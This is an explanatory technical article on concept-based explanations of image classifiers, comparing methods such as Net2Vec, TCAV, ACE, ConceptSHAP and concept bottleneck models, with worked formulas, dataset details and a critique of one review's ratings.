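# Concept-based explanation of image classifiers: six methods compared on concept data, local and global explanation, accuracy and computational cost

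## What a concept-based explanation is, and six ways to produce one

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures and compute each answer through millions of multiplications that mean nothing to a person reading them. A concept-based explanation explains those answers using properties that a person can name or recognise in an image ("striped", "has a curved beak") instead of individual pixels. The field is young, and the survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) starts with papers from 2017. Medical images are a frequent test case. A radiologist who receives an arthritis grade from a network may want to know whether a bone spur in the x-ray contributed to it, and what the grade would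 be if the spur turned out to be an artefact. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to motivate its method.

### From a zebra photograph to a score

VGG-16, a widely used classifier design, receives a photograph of a zebra standing in grass as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers. The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output.

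In a network of this type, most layers consist of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the layer's input. At each position the network multiplies the values under the grid by the weights and adds up the products, so a large sum means the patch under the grid resembles the filter's pattern. A filter for edges between dark and light responds all along the zebra's flank. Later filters work on the responses of earlier ones and can pick out larger things. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) matched AlexNet's filters to labelled concepts and found mostly colours and textures in the first two layers, with more objects and parts of objects in the fifth.

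The numbers that a layer produces for one image are its activations. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) reports that a late layer of VGG-16 produces 512 values at each of 49 positions, and that each position draws on a square of 164 by 164 pixels in the picture. At this layer, the zebra photograph is represented by a list of 25,088 numbers. That list is a point in a space with 25,088 dimensions, where photographs with similar activations are close together.

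The final layers turn the activations into one raw score for each class, called a logit. A standard formula converts logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes. If the logit for "zebra" exceeds the logit for "horse" by 4, the network gives "zebra" about 55 times the probability of "horse".

One more quantity matters for everything that follows. The gradient of a logit is the rate at which it changes when some earlier number changes slightly. For class *k* and the pixel at position (*a*, *b*) of image *x*, it is

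∂*h*ₖ(*x*) / ∂*x*ₐ,ᵦ

where *h*ₖ(*x*) is the logit of class *k*. The same derivative exists for activations, so one can also compute how the zebra logit would respond to a small move through activation space.

### What a heatmap leaves open

The usual explanation of a prediction refers only to pixels. A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the picture to show how much each region mattered. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists half a dozen methods for making one. The simplest takes the gradient of the logit with respect to each pixel. Grad-CAM, probably the best known, takes each filter's map of responses at a late layer, weights it by the gradient, and adds the maps into one coarse picture.

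If the heatmap for the zebra highlights the animal's flank and not the grass, that is evidence that the network doesn't rely on the background. But the heatmap doesn't show whether the network relies on the stripes, the black and white colors, or the horse-like body shape. Each would lead to different mistakes. The network may label a striped sofa "zebra" if it relies on stripes, or a horse if it relies on body shape.

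Poeta and colleagues describe the gap as one between which part of an image a network uses and what it recognizes there. *CE-FAM* (2025) makes a similar complaint, that heatmaps leave users to work out what the highlighted regions mean, and *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the same one. Both keep the heatmap and add concepts to it, showing where each concept appears in the image and how it contributes to the prediction.

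*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) raises two further objections. A heatmap covers one picture, so anyone who wants a conclusion about a whole class has to inspect pictures one by one. Viewers also can't use heatmaps to answer questions of their own. For example, if the ears are brighter in one cat's heatmap than in another's, the viewer still can't tell how important ears are to the class "cat". The paper also cites work in which networks with random weights produced heatmaps similar to those of trained networks. People can misread heatmaps as well. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) recalls an experiment in which participants saw identical pixel-based explanations and confidently found support for contradictory conclusions. Better heatmaps might fix the technical unreliability, but they still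 wouldn't explain anything in words.

### What counts as a concept

Definitions of "concept" are loose. Poeta and colleagues quote a broad one, "any abstraction, such as a colour, an object, or even an idea". For images, a concept usually means a property that a person can name or recognise in a picture, such as a texture, a colour, a part or an object. In *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) include anything that natural language can describe, so "fluffy", "ear" and "fluffy ear" are all concepts.

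Ghorbani and colleagues set three requirements for a concept rather than defining the word precisely. An example of a concept must mean something on its own, and roughly the same thing to different people, which rules out a single pixel but not a patch of stripes. Examples of one concept must look alike and differ from examples of other concepts. The concept must also be important, meaning that it is necessary for predicting the class correctly. Unlike the first two requirements, importance depends on the classifier as much as the concept. "Striped" is still a concept if a network ignores stripes, and an analyst would want to find that out. It is therefore cleaner to measure importance than to require it. An importance score is a number that measures how much a concept matters to a prediction or to a class.

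A method must link a concept to the network's internal values before it can measure anything, so Lee and colleagues split a concept's representation into a part for people (example images or a word) and a part inside the network. The internal part can be a single filter, which is the simplest choice, but it is more often a direction in activation space. If the activations for photographs of striped things tend to lie further along some direction than those for random photographs, that direction can represent "striped". Kim and colleagues call such a direction a concept activation vector, or CAV.

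Kim and colleagues also define interpretation mathematically. They represent the network's state in a space *E*ₘ, whose axes are pixels and activations, and human thought in a space *E*ₕ, whose axes are concepts. An interpretation is a function *g*: *E*ₘ → *E*ₕ. They concede that no such function will be complete, because some of what the network computes may match no human concept, and no finite set of concepts covers everything people can think of.

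### Where the methods differ

The concepts in an explanation can be predefined or discovered. People choose predefined concepts in advance and specify them through labels, example images or words. Discovered concepts come from an algorithm that searches images or activations for recurring patterns, which people then name if they can. Ghorbani and colleagues object to predefined concepts because the list of candidates is endless and an analyst may never think of the right one. Lee and colleagues note that discovered patterns may be uninterpretable and that people still have to name them manually.

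A local explanation covers one image, such as why a classifier labeled a particular photograph "zebra". A global explanation covers a whole class or dataset, such as how much stripes matter to zebra predictions in general. A doctor with one patient needs a local explanation, while someone checking a classifier for a bias before release needs a global one. Kim and colleagues warn that local explanations of two images from the same class can contradict each other, which lowers users' trust.

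Methods also differ in whether they explain an existing classifier or build concepts into a new one. Post-hoc methods analyse a classifier that is already trained. Methods that build concepts in usually use a concept bottleneck, a layer of concept scores from which the model computes its prediction. Kim and colleagues favour post-hoc analysis because rebuilding a model that already performs well takes substantial resources. Koh and colleagues answer that post-hoc analysis can fail when the network never learned the concept, and that it offers no straightforward way to intervene.

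Intervention means changing a concept score or a weight by hand to see or correct the resulting prediction. The radiologist who recognises the bone spur as an artefact can set its score to zero, which changes the arthritis grade. This intervention is local because it affects only one x-ray. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) describes a global intervention, in which the user edits the weight that connects a concept to a class and so changes every later prediction.

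### Three separate costs

"Cost" here can mean the human work of labeling which images show which concepts, the accuracy a classifier loses when its builder makes it base its predictions on concepts, or the processor time for training and analysis.

Concept data, computation and accuracy need to be compared separately, because a method can do well on one and badly on another. Kim and colleagues used a search engine to collect as few as 30 images for a concept, and their method doesn't change the classifier, so accuracy is unaffected. A bottleneck trained from scratch needs concept labels for its training images. Labeling requires no computation, but in medicine it can take years of expert time. Converting a trained classifier into a bottleneck can require few labels and little computation but still produce a classifier that is less accurate than the original.

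### Six methods and three datasets

Six methods cover most combinations of these choices:

- Net2Vec, which Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, introduced, learns a weight for every filter in a layer so that the weighted responses together detect a labelled concept.
- TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), published by Kim and colleagues in 2017, fits a direction to example images of a concept and reports the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction raises the class's logit.
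- ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), published by Ghorbani and colleagues in 2019, cuts images of a class into segments, groups segments with similar activations into concepts and gives each group a TCAV score.
- ConceptSHAP, published by Yeh and colleagues in 2019, starts from a discovered set of concepts that suffices to recover most of the classifier's predictions and divides the credit for that recovery among them.
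- The concept bottleneck model (CBM), in the form that Koh and colleagues gave it in 2020, first predicts labelled concepts from the image and then predicts the class from those concepts alone.
- The post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM), published by Yuksekgonul and colleagues in 2022, converts a trained network's activations into concept scores and fits a new, simple classifier to them.

The last of these is partly post hoc and partly built in. It starts from a trained network but replaces the final step, so it explains the new classifier's predictions rather than the original network's.

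Three datasets recur throughout this literature. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes CUB, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 312 yes-or-no attributes such as belly colour. Crowd workers supplied the attributes and made some errors. Bau and colleagues built Broden by merging five existing collections. It labels 1,197 concepts ranging from colours to whole scenes, many of them pixel by pixel. Most of the classifiers under study were trained on the standard subset of ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes.

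Broden is usually used as a probe dataset, which means its images define the concepts but the classifier was trained on other images. CUB is often used both to define the concepts and to train the classifier. Labeling CUB took considerable work, as annotators answered 28 questions about each photograph, or about 330,000 in total. CUB and ImageNet share some pictures (Caltech, 2011), so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on part of the CUB test set.

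### One review's ratings

*Navigating the landscape of concept-supported XAI* (explainable AI), by Shams Khoozani, Md Sabri and colleagues (2024), rates 21 methods on eleven properties. The table gives its ratings for the six methods above, with ticks and crosses changed to "yes" and "no". These ratings are the judgement of one review, which its journal accepted in November 2023. The sections below check them against the original papers and later experiments.

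| Property | Net2Vec | TCAV | ACE | ConceptSHAP | CBM | PCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined concepts | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Concept discovery | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Data-efficient | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Local explanation | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Global explanation | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Importance score | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
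| Trade-off with accuracy | yes | no | no | no | low | low |
| Multimodal | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Computing cost | n/a | n/a | low | low | high | low |
| Local intervention by the user | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Global intervention by the user | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

"Multimodal" refers to the use of text alongside images. PCBM is marked "yes" because it can take concepts from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts that places both in one space. PCBM can therefore get a direction for "stripes" from the word itself, without any labelled pictures, which is also why the reviewers call it data-efficient.

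Some entries look doubtful even before any experiment. The reviewers list an accuracy trade-off for Net2Vec, but Fong and Vedaldi only record the activations of a pre-trained network and don't change its predictions. The review elsewhere classes Net2Vec as a built-in method, which may explain the entry. The reviewers also list no importance score for either bottleneck model. But the new classifier inside a PCBM has a readable weight for each concept and class, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues use those weights to show which concepts point to a malignant skin lesion. Whether these weights count as importance scores depends on how the term is defined.

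The computing row is the hardest to interpret. Shams Khoozani and colleagues write that global explanations take a lot of computation and local ones can take less. But in their table, ACE and ConceptSHAP, which they class as purely global, are rated "low", while the CBM, which they class as purely local, has the only "high" rating of the six. They explain the CBM's rating by saying that bottleneck models rely on binarised concepts (scored as present or absent), but PCBM is also a bottleneck model and is rated "low". They give no rating for TCAV or Net2Vec.

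## How Net2Vec finds labelled concepts in combinations of filters

Net2Vec builds on Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues used to match AlexNet's filters to labelled concepts. Both methods run an unmodified trained network on a probe dataset in which annotators have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. This annotation is slow and expensive. Network Dissection compares the marked pixels with the responses of one filter at a time, while Net2Vec compares them with a weighted combination of the responses of all the filters in a layer.

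### Scoring one filter

A filter's responses to one image form a small grid, its activation map, which has 13 by 13 positions in AlexNet's fifth layer. Bau and colleagues turn this map into a mask that assigns yes or no to every pixel. They collect the filter's responses at every position in every Broden image and choose a threshold that only 0.5% of those responses exceed. Then they enlarge the map to the size of the annotated image and mark the pixels where the response reaches the threshold.

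The score compares the filter's mask, *M*, with the annotators' mask for a concept, *L*:

IoU = |*M* ∩ *L*| / |*M* ∪ *L*|

IoU stands for intersection over union, the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them. Suppose the filter's mask has 120 pixels, the annotated mask for "wheel" has 100, and 80 pixels are in both. The union has 120 + 100 − 80 = 140 pixels, so the score is 80/140, or about 0.57. The 40 pixels wrongly included in the filter's mask and the 20 missing from it both lower the score.

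For a whole dataset, Bau and colleagues add up the intersections across images and divide by the sum of the unions. They call a filter a detector for a concept if the result exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two 100-pixel masks exceed it with an overlap of only 8 pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

People also checked the labels by looking at the image patches that most strongly activated each filter of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Among the fifth-layer filters that people could interpret, raters accepted the automatic label for 71% and a label written by a person for 91%. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has too few labels for the simple patterns there.

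In another experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether it makes sense to label single filters. They replaced the 256 responses in the fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of them (mathematically, a rotation of activation space) and again counted the distinct concepts that had a detector. The number fell by 80%, so concepts line up with individual filters far more often than with random directions. But the experiment tested only random mixtures, and a mixture chosen to fit a concept might still detect it better than the best single filter.

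### Learning the combination

Fong and Vedaldi tested this by learning one weight per filter for each concept. To locate a concept in an image, they threshold every filter's map as Network Dissection does, multiply each result by the filter's weight, and add:

*M*(*x*; *w*) = σ( Σₖ *w*ₖ · 1[*A*ₖ(*x*) > *T*ₖ] )

Here *A*ₖ(*x*) is the activation map of filter *k* for image *x*, and *T*ₖ is that filter's threshold. The bracket equals 1 where the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. If three filters are active at a position and their weights are 2, 1 and −0.5, the sum is 2.5 and the output is 0.92, which strongly indicates the concept. The negative weight means that the third filter's activity counts against the concept.

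Fitting adjusts the weights to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over positions and images:

α · *M* · *L* + (1 − α) · (1 − *M*) · (1 − *L*)

The first term rewards high outputs on the concept and the second rewards low outputs elsewhere. The constant α is 1 minus the average share of an image that the concept covers. For a concept that fills 1% of an image on average, α is 0.99, and each concept pixel counts 99 times as much as a background pixel. This correction is needed because weights that labelled every pixel as background would be right for 99% of pixels.

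This objective is not convex, so fitting can get stuck at a poor solution, as Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) point out in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*. They used the same objective to fit weights to single images. In one layer of the object detector YOLOv5, fitting failed completely for 73% of the samples when all weights started at 1, and for 22% when they started at 0.

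Fong and Vedaldi also fit a second set of weights that only has to decide whether the concept appears anywhere in the image:

*f*(*x*; *w*, *b*) = σ( *b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ · *ā*ₖ(*x*) )

where *ā*ₖ(*x*) is the average of filter *k*'s map and *b* is a constant. This version uses the standard loss for yes-or-no problems, binary cross-entropy. With *y* = 1 for images that contain the concept and *y* = 0 for the rest, the loss is −[*y* log *f* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *f*)], which grows steeply when the output is confident and wrong. They train and test on equal numbers of images with and without the concept, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

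The random rotation that removed 80% of the single-filter detectors would not affect what this second version can detect, because rotating the weights along with the activations leaves the weighted sum unchanged.

### How much a combination adds

Fong and Vedaldi fitted weights in each of AlexNet's five layers of filters, for 682 concepts in the locating task and 1,189 in the yes-or-no task. For most concepts, the weighted combination beat the best single filter. *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'* reports that the largest gains were about 0.4 in IoU and 0.5 in accuracy. In the yes-or-no task, 0.5 is the difference between guessing and a perfect score. Single filters in early layers can be useless for that task. For example, the best first-layer filter for "train" was right 44% of the time.

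The combination did worse for a minority of concepts. In the locating task, most of the failures involve concepts that fill about 1% of an image, or fewer than two of the 169 positions in a fifth-layer map. In the yes-or-no task, most involve concepts with fewer than 100 training examples, which is not much data for fitting 256 weights.

The number of filters needed depends on the concept and the task. Fong and Vedaldi refitted the weights using only the filters that had received the largest weights. Average accuracy in the yes-or-no task stopped improving at around 40 to 50 filters, less than a fifth of the filters in the fifth layer. In the locating task, results for "airplane" and "sofa" kept improving as filters were added, while results for "bird" and "cow" peaked at a small number of filters and then declined slightly, probably from overfitting. Mikriukov and colleagues test a reduced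 version of Net2Vec with 16 filters, the number they say Fong and Vedaldi recommend for objects.

The images that activate a filter most strongly are a poor guide to the concepts it helps detect. Filter 96 in the fifth layer is the best single filter for "train", yet the first photograph of a train ranks only 27th among the images that activate it most. When images are ranked by the learned combination of filters instead, trains appear much more often near the top, though so do buses and a washing machine.

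A single filter can also respond to several concepts. The 682 concepts average 2.7 per filter in the fifth layer, but they are spread unevenly. One first-layer filter is the best match for 25 concepts, including "aquarium", "swimming pool" and "sea", presumably because it responds to blue. However, its scores for these concepts range from 0.25 down to zero, so being the best match means little by itself. Thirteen fifth-layer filters provide better evidence, as each scores above 0.15 for more than one concept on both training and validation images. The table shows four of them, with validation scores.

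| Filter | Concepts and IoU |
|---|---|
| 66 | sheep 0.21, horse 0.21, cow 0.20 |
| 130 | cat 0.26, dog 0.15 |
| 248 | labyrinth 0.28, swirly 0.18, bicycle 0.18, steering wheel 0.15, paisley 0.15 |
| 255 | striped 0.34, banded 0.20, zigzagged 0.17 |

Fong and Vedaldi suspect that some of these filters, despite being matched to several labels, each respond to one coherent thing that has no label in Broden. Filter 66 seems to respond to the torso of a farm animal, and filter 248 to circular, swirling patterns.

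The results also hold for VGG16 and GoogLeNet, though they differ between layers. In GoogLeNet, two middle layers with 14 by 14 maps perform better than the later layers, which have 7 by 7 maps. Resolution can't fully explain this, because the same two layers also perform better than the late layers of VGG16, whose maps are 14 by 14 too.

### Comparing and adding concept vectors

The weights for a concept form a vector, with 256 entries in AlexNet's fifth layer. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors measures how similarly the layer represents the two concepts. The cosine is 1 if the filters have the same relative weights in both vectors and 0 if the vectors are at right angles.

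When Fong and Vedaldi grouped the vectors automatically, one group from the locating task contained "dog", "cat", "horse" and "sheep" along with "ear", "tail", "muzzle" and "fur". Groups from the yes-or-no task depended more on surroundings. "Mountain" was grouped with "water", "boat" and "sea" in that task, but with "rock" and "cliff" in the locating task. This makes sense, since background helps show that an image contains a boat but doesn't help separate the boat's pixels from the water.

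One can also add vectors, filter by filter, and look for the concept whose vector is closest to the sum. Mikriukov and colleagues cite an example from the Net2Vec paper in which "wood" plus "green" comes out near "tree". This shows how the fitted vectors relate to each other, but not that the network recognises a tree by first finding wood and then green.

### Present in the network, or used by it

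A high Net2Vec score means that a layer contains enough information to detect a concept, but not that the classifier uses that information. Suppose a layer has one filter for stripes and one for grass, and the network computes the zebra logit as 5 times the first response plus 0 times the second. Net2Vec would easily find "grass" by putting all its weight on the second filter, even though swapping the grass for sand would not change the zebra logit.

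The fitted weights may not even track the concept itself. If most of the grass in the probe images had zebras standing on it, the fit for "grass" could give some weight to the stripe filter. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes this as a general problem with training a separate classifier on a network's activations, because the classifier may pick up a correlation that the network never relies on.

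A low score is also weak evidence that a layer does not represent a concept. Net2Vec uses only linear combinations of filters, so it can miss a concept that the layer represents in a more complicated way. It also performs poorly on small or rare concepts, even when the network recognises them.

If the next layer undoes Bau and colleagues' rotation, the network gives exactly the same answers as before but has 80% fewer single-filter detectors. The number of these detectors therefore depends on how a layer arranges its information, and two networks that behave identically can have very different numbers of them.

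To find out whether a network uses a concept, one has to change something and see how the output changes. Lee, Lanza and Wermter describe such an experiment on image-generating networks, in which researchers removed the units for "tree" and got scenes with fewer trees. Net2Vec has no comparable step. Its IoU score measures how well the filters locate a concept, not how the concept affects a prediction. This undermines one rating in the 2024 review by Shams Khoozani and colleagues, which counts IoU as an importance score for Net2Vec.

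### Two labels that don't fit

The same review classes Net2Vec as intrinsic, or built-in, which it defines as operating during training. But Net2Vec analyses an already trained network, and Mikriukov and colleagues call Net2Vec post hoc. The review itself labels Network Dissection post hoc, although the two methods treat the network in the same way.

The review also ticks "concept discovery" for Net2Vec, a term it uses elsewhere for finding concepts automatically without labels. But Net2Vec can't return a concept that is missing from its probe dataset. The paper's nearest example of discovery is the farm-animal torso, which Fong and Vedaldi found by looking at images.

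### What later work does with the approach

Some researchers have kept to single filters and tried to describe them better. Lee, Lanza and Wermter's survey covers labels that combine concepts logically, such as "water or river, but not blue". It also covers MILAN, which writes a phrase for each filter, and CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to choose from 20,000 common English words. *LINE* (2026) gets its labels from a language model, needs no training and also works on vision transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The logical combinations still depend on IoU with annotated masks. MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and *LINE* don't need these masks, but labels found without them can be unstable. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), CLIP-Dissect labelled one neuron "python" with 100 probe images, "sculpture"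 with 1,000, "reptiles" with 10,000 and "python" again with 50,000.

Later work still uses the idea of a learned combination. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) fits a linear separator for each concept to a transformer's activations, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) assumes that concepts correspond to directions. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) attach linear concept detectors to a trained network to test rules such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". In *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) mistakenly write that Net2Vec probes individual neurons, which is true only of Network Dissection, though their remark that Net2Vec examines one layer at a time is fair.

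Mikriukov and colleagues still regard Net2Vec as the state of the art for locating predefined concepts, but they question whether one vector per concept is enough. In six networks, including transformers and object detectors, they fit a separate vector to each image and then look for clusters among the vectors. The vectors for "car" split into nearby, mid-distance and distant cars, and those for "car", "bus" and "truck" partly overlap. Fitting a single vector to as few as 50 to 100 images averages out the smaller groups, so a vector for "car" can score well overall even when the network represents some kinds of car quite differently.

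## How TCAV tests a classifier with example images of a concept

Unlike Net2Vec, TCAV tests whether the classifier uses a concept. Both methods fit a linear classifier to a layer's activations, but TCAV then computes how a class's logit would change if the activations moved slightly towards the concept. TCAV also needs much less annotation, because an analyst only has to collect images that show the concept, without marking any pixels.

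### From example images to a direction

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's zebra predictions. In the procedure of Kim and colleagues, the analyst gathers one set of images of striped things and one set of random images, and chooses a layer. The network turns every image into a list of activations at that layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups. It looks for a vector *v* and a constant *b* such that

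*v* · *a* + *b* > 0

for the activations *a* of the striped images, and below 0 for those of the random images. (The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.) The points where the sum is exactly zero form a flat boundary through activation space. The CAV is the vector *v*, scaled to length 1. It is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the striped side.

This linear classifier's accuracy on new images is a first check on the CAV, since a CAV that can't separate striped images from random ones is a poor representation of stripes. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy for colours was high throughout a network, while accuracy for people and objects rose in later layers.

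As a second check, analysts can sort images by how closely their activations align with a CAV. When Kim and colleagues sorted images of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the example photographs wore suits. A CAV represents whatever its example images have in common, whether or not the analyst intended it.

The analyst can also replace the random images with images of related concepts, such as dots and meshes. The resulting "relative CAV" represents what distinguishes stripes from other textures. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments.

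### From the direction to a score

The next step uses photographs of the class, in this case zebras. For each photograph *x*, TCAV computes the derivative of the zebra logit along the CAV:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*ₖ(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of activations, *h*ₖ is the part of the network that turns them into the logit of class *k*, and ∇*h*ₖ is its gradient, with one derivative per activation. In a layer with only two activations, the gradient might be (2, −1) and the CAV (0.6, 0.8). The directional derivative is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a step of length 0.1 towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit by about 0.04.

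The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive derivative:

TCAV = (number of images of class *k* with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of images of class *k*)

A score of 0.9 means that a small step towards stripes would raise the zebra logit for 90% of the zebra photographs, not that stripes account for 90% of the prediction. A score near 0.5 is usually read as no consistent effect, and a score near 0 means that the step would lower the logit for nearly all the photographs.

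### What counting signs leaves out

Suppose five zebra photographs have derivatives of 0.9, 0.2, 0.01, −0.1 and −3.0. Three of the five are positive, so the score is 0.6 and stripes appear to count slightly towards "zebra". But the mean derivative is about −0.4, because of the single large negative value. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends only on signs and that a different measure could include magnitude. The advantage of counting signs is that a single extreme image can't dominate the result.

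If the third photograph's derivative changed from 0.01 to −0.01, the score would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, and the concept would switch from favouring the class to opposing it. Such changes happen because each run uses a different sample of random images and so produces a slightly different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that an analyst may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images. But the variance of the TCAV score often stops shrinking, because derivatives near zero keep changing sign no matter how precise the CAV becomes. They recommend dividing the random images among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores.

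In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) dispute that advice. They replace each image's yes-or-no vote with a gradual one, Φ(*S*/τ), where τ is the standard deviation of the derivative across random samples. The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. If τ is 0.1 for all five photographs in the example, their votes are 1.00, 0.98, 0.54, 0.16 and 0.00, and the score is 0.54. Assuming that CAVs vary normally, they prove that a flatter version of this curve matches the expected value of the averaged score, with no larger variance. This version needs only one CAV, trained on all the images. The method is a good repair for unstable votes, but it still doesn't account for magnitude. The photograph with a derivative of −3.0 still has only one vote out of five, so the score stays above 0.5 although the mean derivative is negative.

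Just before the logits, the count breaks down completely. A linear output layer computes

*h*ₖ(*a*) = *w*ₖ · *a* + *b*ₖ

and the gradient of this expression is *w*ₖ, whatever the image. Every zebra photograph therefore has the same derivative, *w*ₖ · *v*, and the score for a single CAV can only be 0 or 1. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, avoid such layers for this reason. In ResNet-50, a common classifier design, they also skip the final layer of filters, because nothing non-linear comes after it. Averaging over many CAVs can produce a score such as 0.7 there, but that number only describes how often the sampling of random images led to a positive sign. It says nothing about differences between zebras.

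### The significance test

Any set of images, even a random one, produces a CAV. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with the same concept images and a new batch of random images each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean of the resulting scores differs from 0.5, and halve the significance threshold (a Bonferroni correction) to reduce false positives.

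Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) consulted the original authors and report in *Best of both worlds* that the published software compares the scores with those of random CAVs, instead of with a fixed 0.5 as in the published description. A random CAV comes from a classifier trained to separate one random set of images from another. Nicolson and colleagues use this version with 30 runs per concept. They find that the random CAVs' scores average close to 0.5 in many cases but not all, so comparing with random CAVs seems safer.

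The test removes some odd results. In one layer of GoogLeNet, it rejected a high score for "dotted" as a concept for zebras. In the layers that passed, "striped" was always the most important of the textures. Other results that passed included "red" for fire engines, "Siberian husky" for dogsleds and, more troublingly, "female" for aprons.

But a significant result only means that the scores differ consistently from the baseline, and the difference can be tiny. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean of 0.52 over 500 runs, against a baseline of 0.5, gives a t-value of about 4.5, well above the usual threshold of about 2. Schrouff and colleagues, who also propose a version of TCAV for single images, show that a concept irrelevant to the task can pass the test too. They trained a network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones in images where the bars' colour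 was random. The network reached 100% accuracy on test images, but colour still passed the significance test in two of the three layers, with smaller derivatives than orientation.

### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues first tested TCAV on a task where they had some idea of the right answer. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and added a one-word caption at the bottom of each. They then trained four networks on versions of this dataset that differed in how often the caption was wrong. In one version the caption always named the correct class, so a network could learn to classify the images from the caption alone.

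They tested each network on photographs without captions, where high accuracy suggests that the network relies on the picture. They also trained one CAV on images of each class and another on captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV score for the picture was high in each. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions increased as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture.

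This is decent evidence that the score tracks what a network uses, although performance without captions is only an approximate measure of that. A network that does well without captions may still use them when they are present.

A comparison with heatmaps used the same networks. Fifty people recruited online each looked at heatmaps for one network, either the one with perfect captions or the one with entirely random captions. Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of heatmap. In each task they saw four images with their heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who were wrong were about as likely to be very confident as people who were right.

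The result is bad for heatmaps, but the study doesn't show that people would have understood TCAV scores any better, because the participants rated heatmaps and never had to interpret the scores.

The third test applied TCAV to a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can destroy sight, on a scale of 0 to 4 from photographs of the retina. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors associate with that grade and a low score to an irrelevant one. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that points to grade 2. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and its sensitivity to these aneurysms is a plausible cause. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight at grade 1, but TCAV provides no way to do that. This is more an illustration than a test,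 because it involved one network and one expert, with no independent check of what the network relied on.

### Concepts that no single direction can represent

A CAV only makes sense if a flat boundary can separate images with the concept from images without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no reason to expect this, because networks are trained to separate classes, not concepts. Their example has four classes at the corners of a square: tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A linear output layer can tell all four apart. But the two striped animals, tigers and zebras, are at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from the lions and cows.

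*Cause and Effect* (2021) reports that, in the third layer of an AlexNet, a linear classifier failed to extract the concept of a caption on the image, while a non-linear one succeeded.

Crabbé and van der Schaar's alternative is to represent a concept by a region, which can consist of several separate clusters. They use a kernel, a function that measures how close two points are, and compute

ρ(*a*) = (mean closeness of *a* to the concept examples) − (mean closeness of *a* to the other examples)

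This quantity is positive near a cluster of concept examples, wherever that cluster is. For efficiency, they fit a kernel-based classifier that draws a curved boundary on the same principle. The concept's side of the boundary is called the concept activation region. They replace the TCAV score with TCAR, the share of a class's images that fall inside this region.

TCAR scores correlated more strongly than TCAV scores with the share of a class's examples that show the concept, according to human annotations. The correlation was 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV on CUB, 1.00 and 0.60 on handwritten digits, and 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeat recordings.

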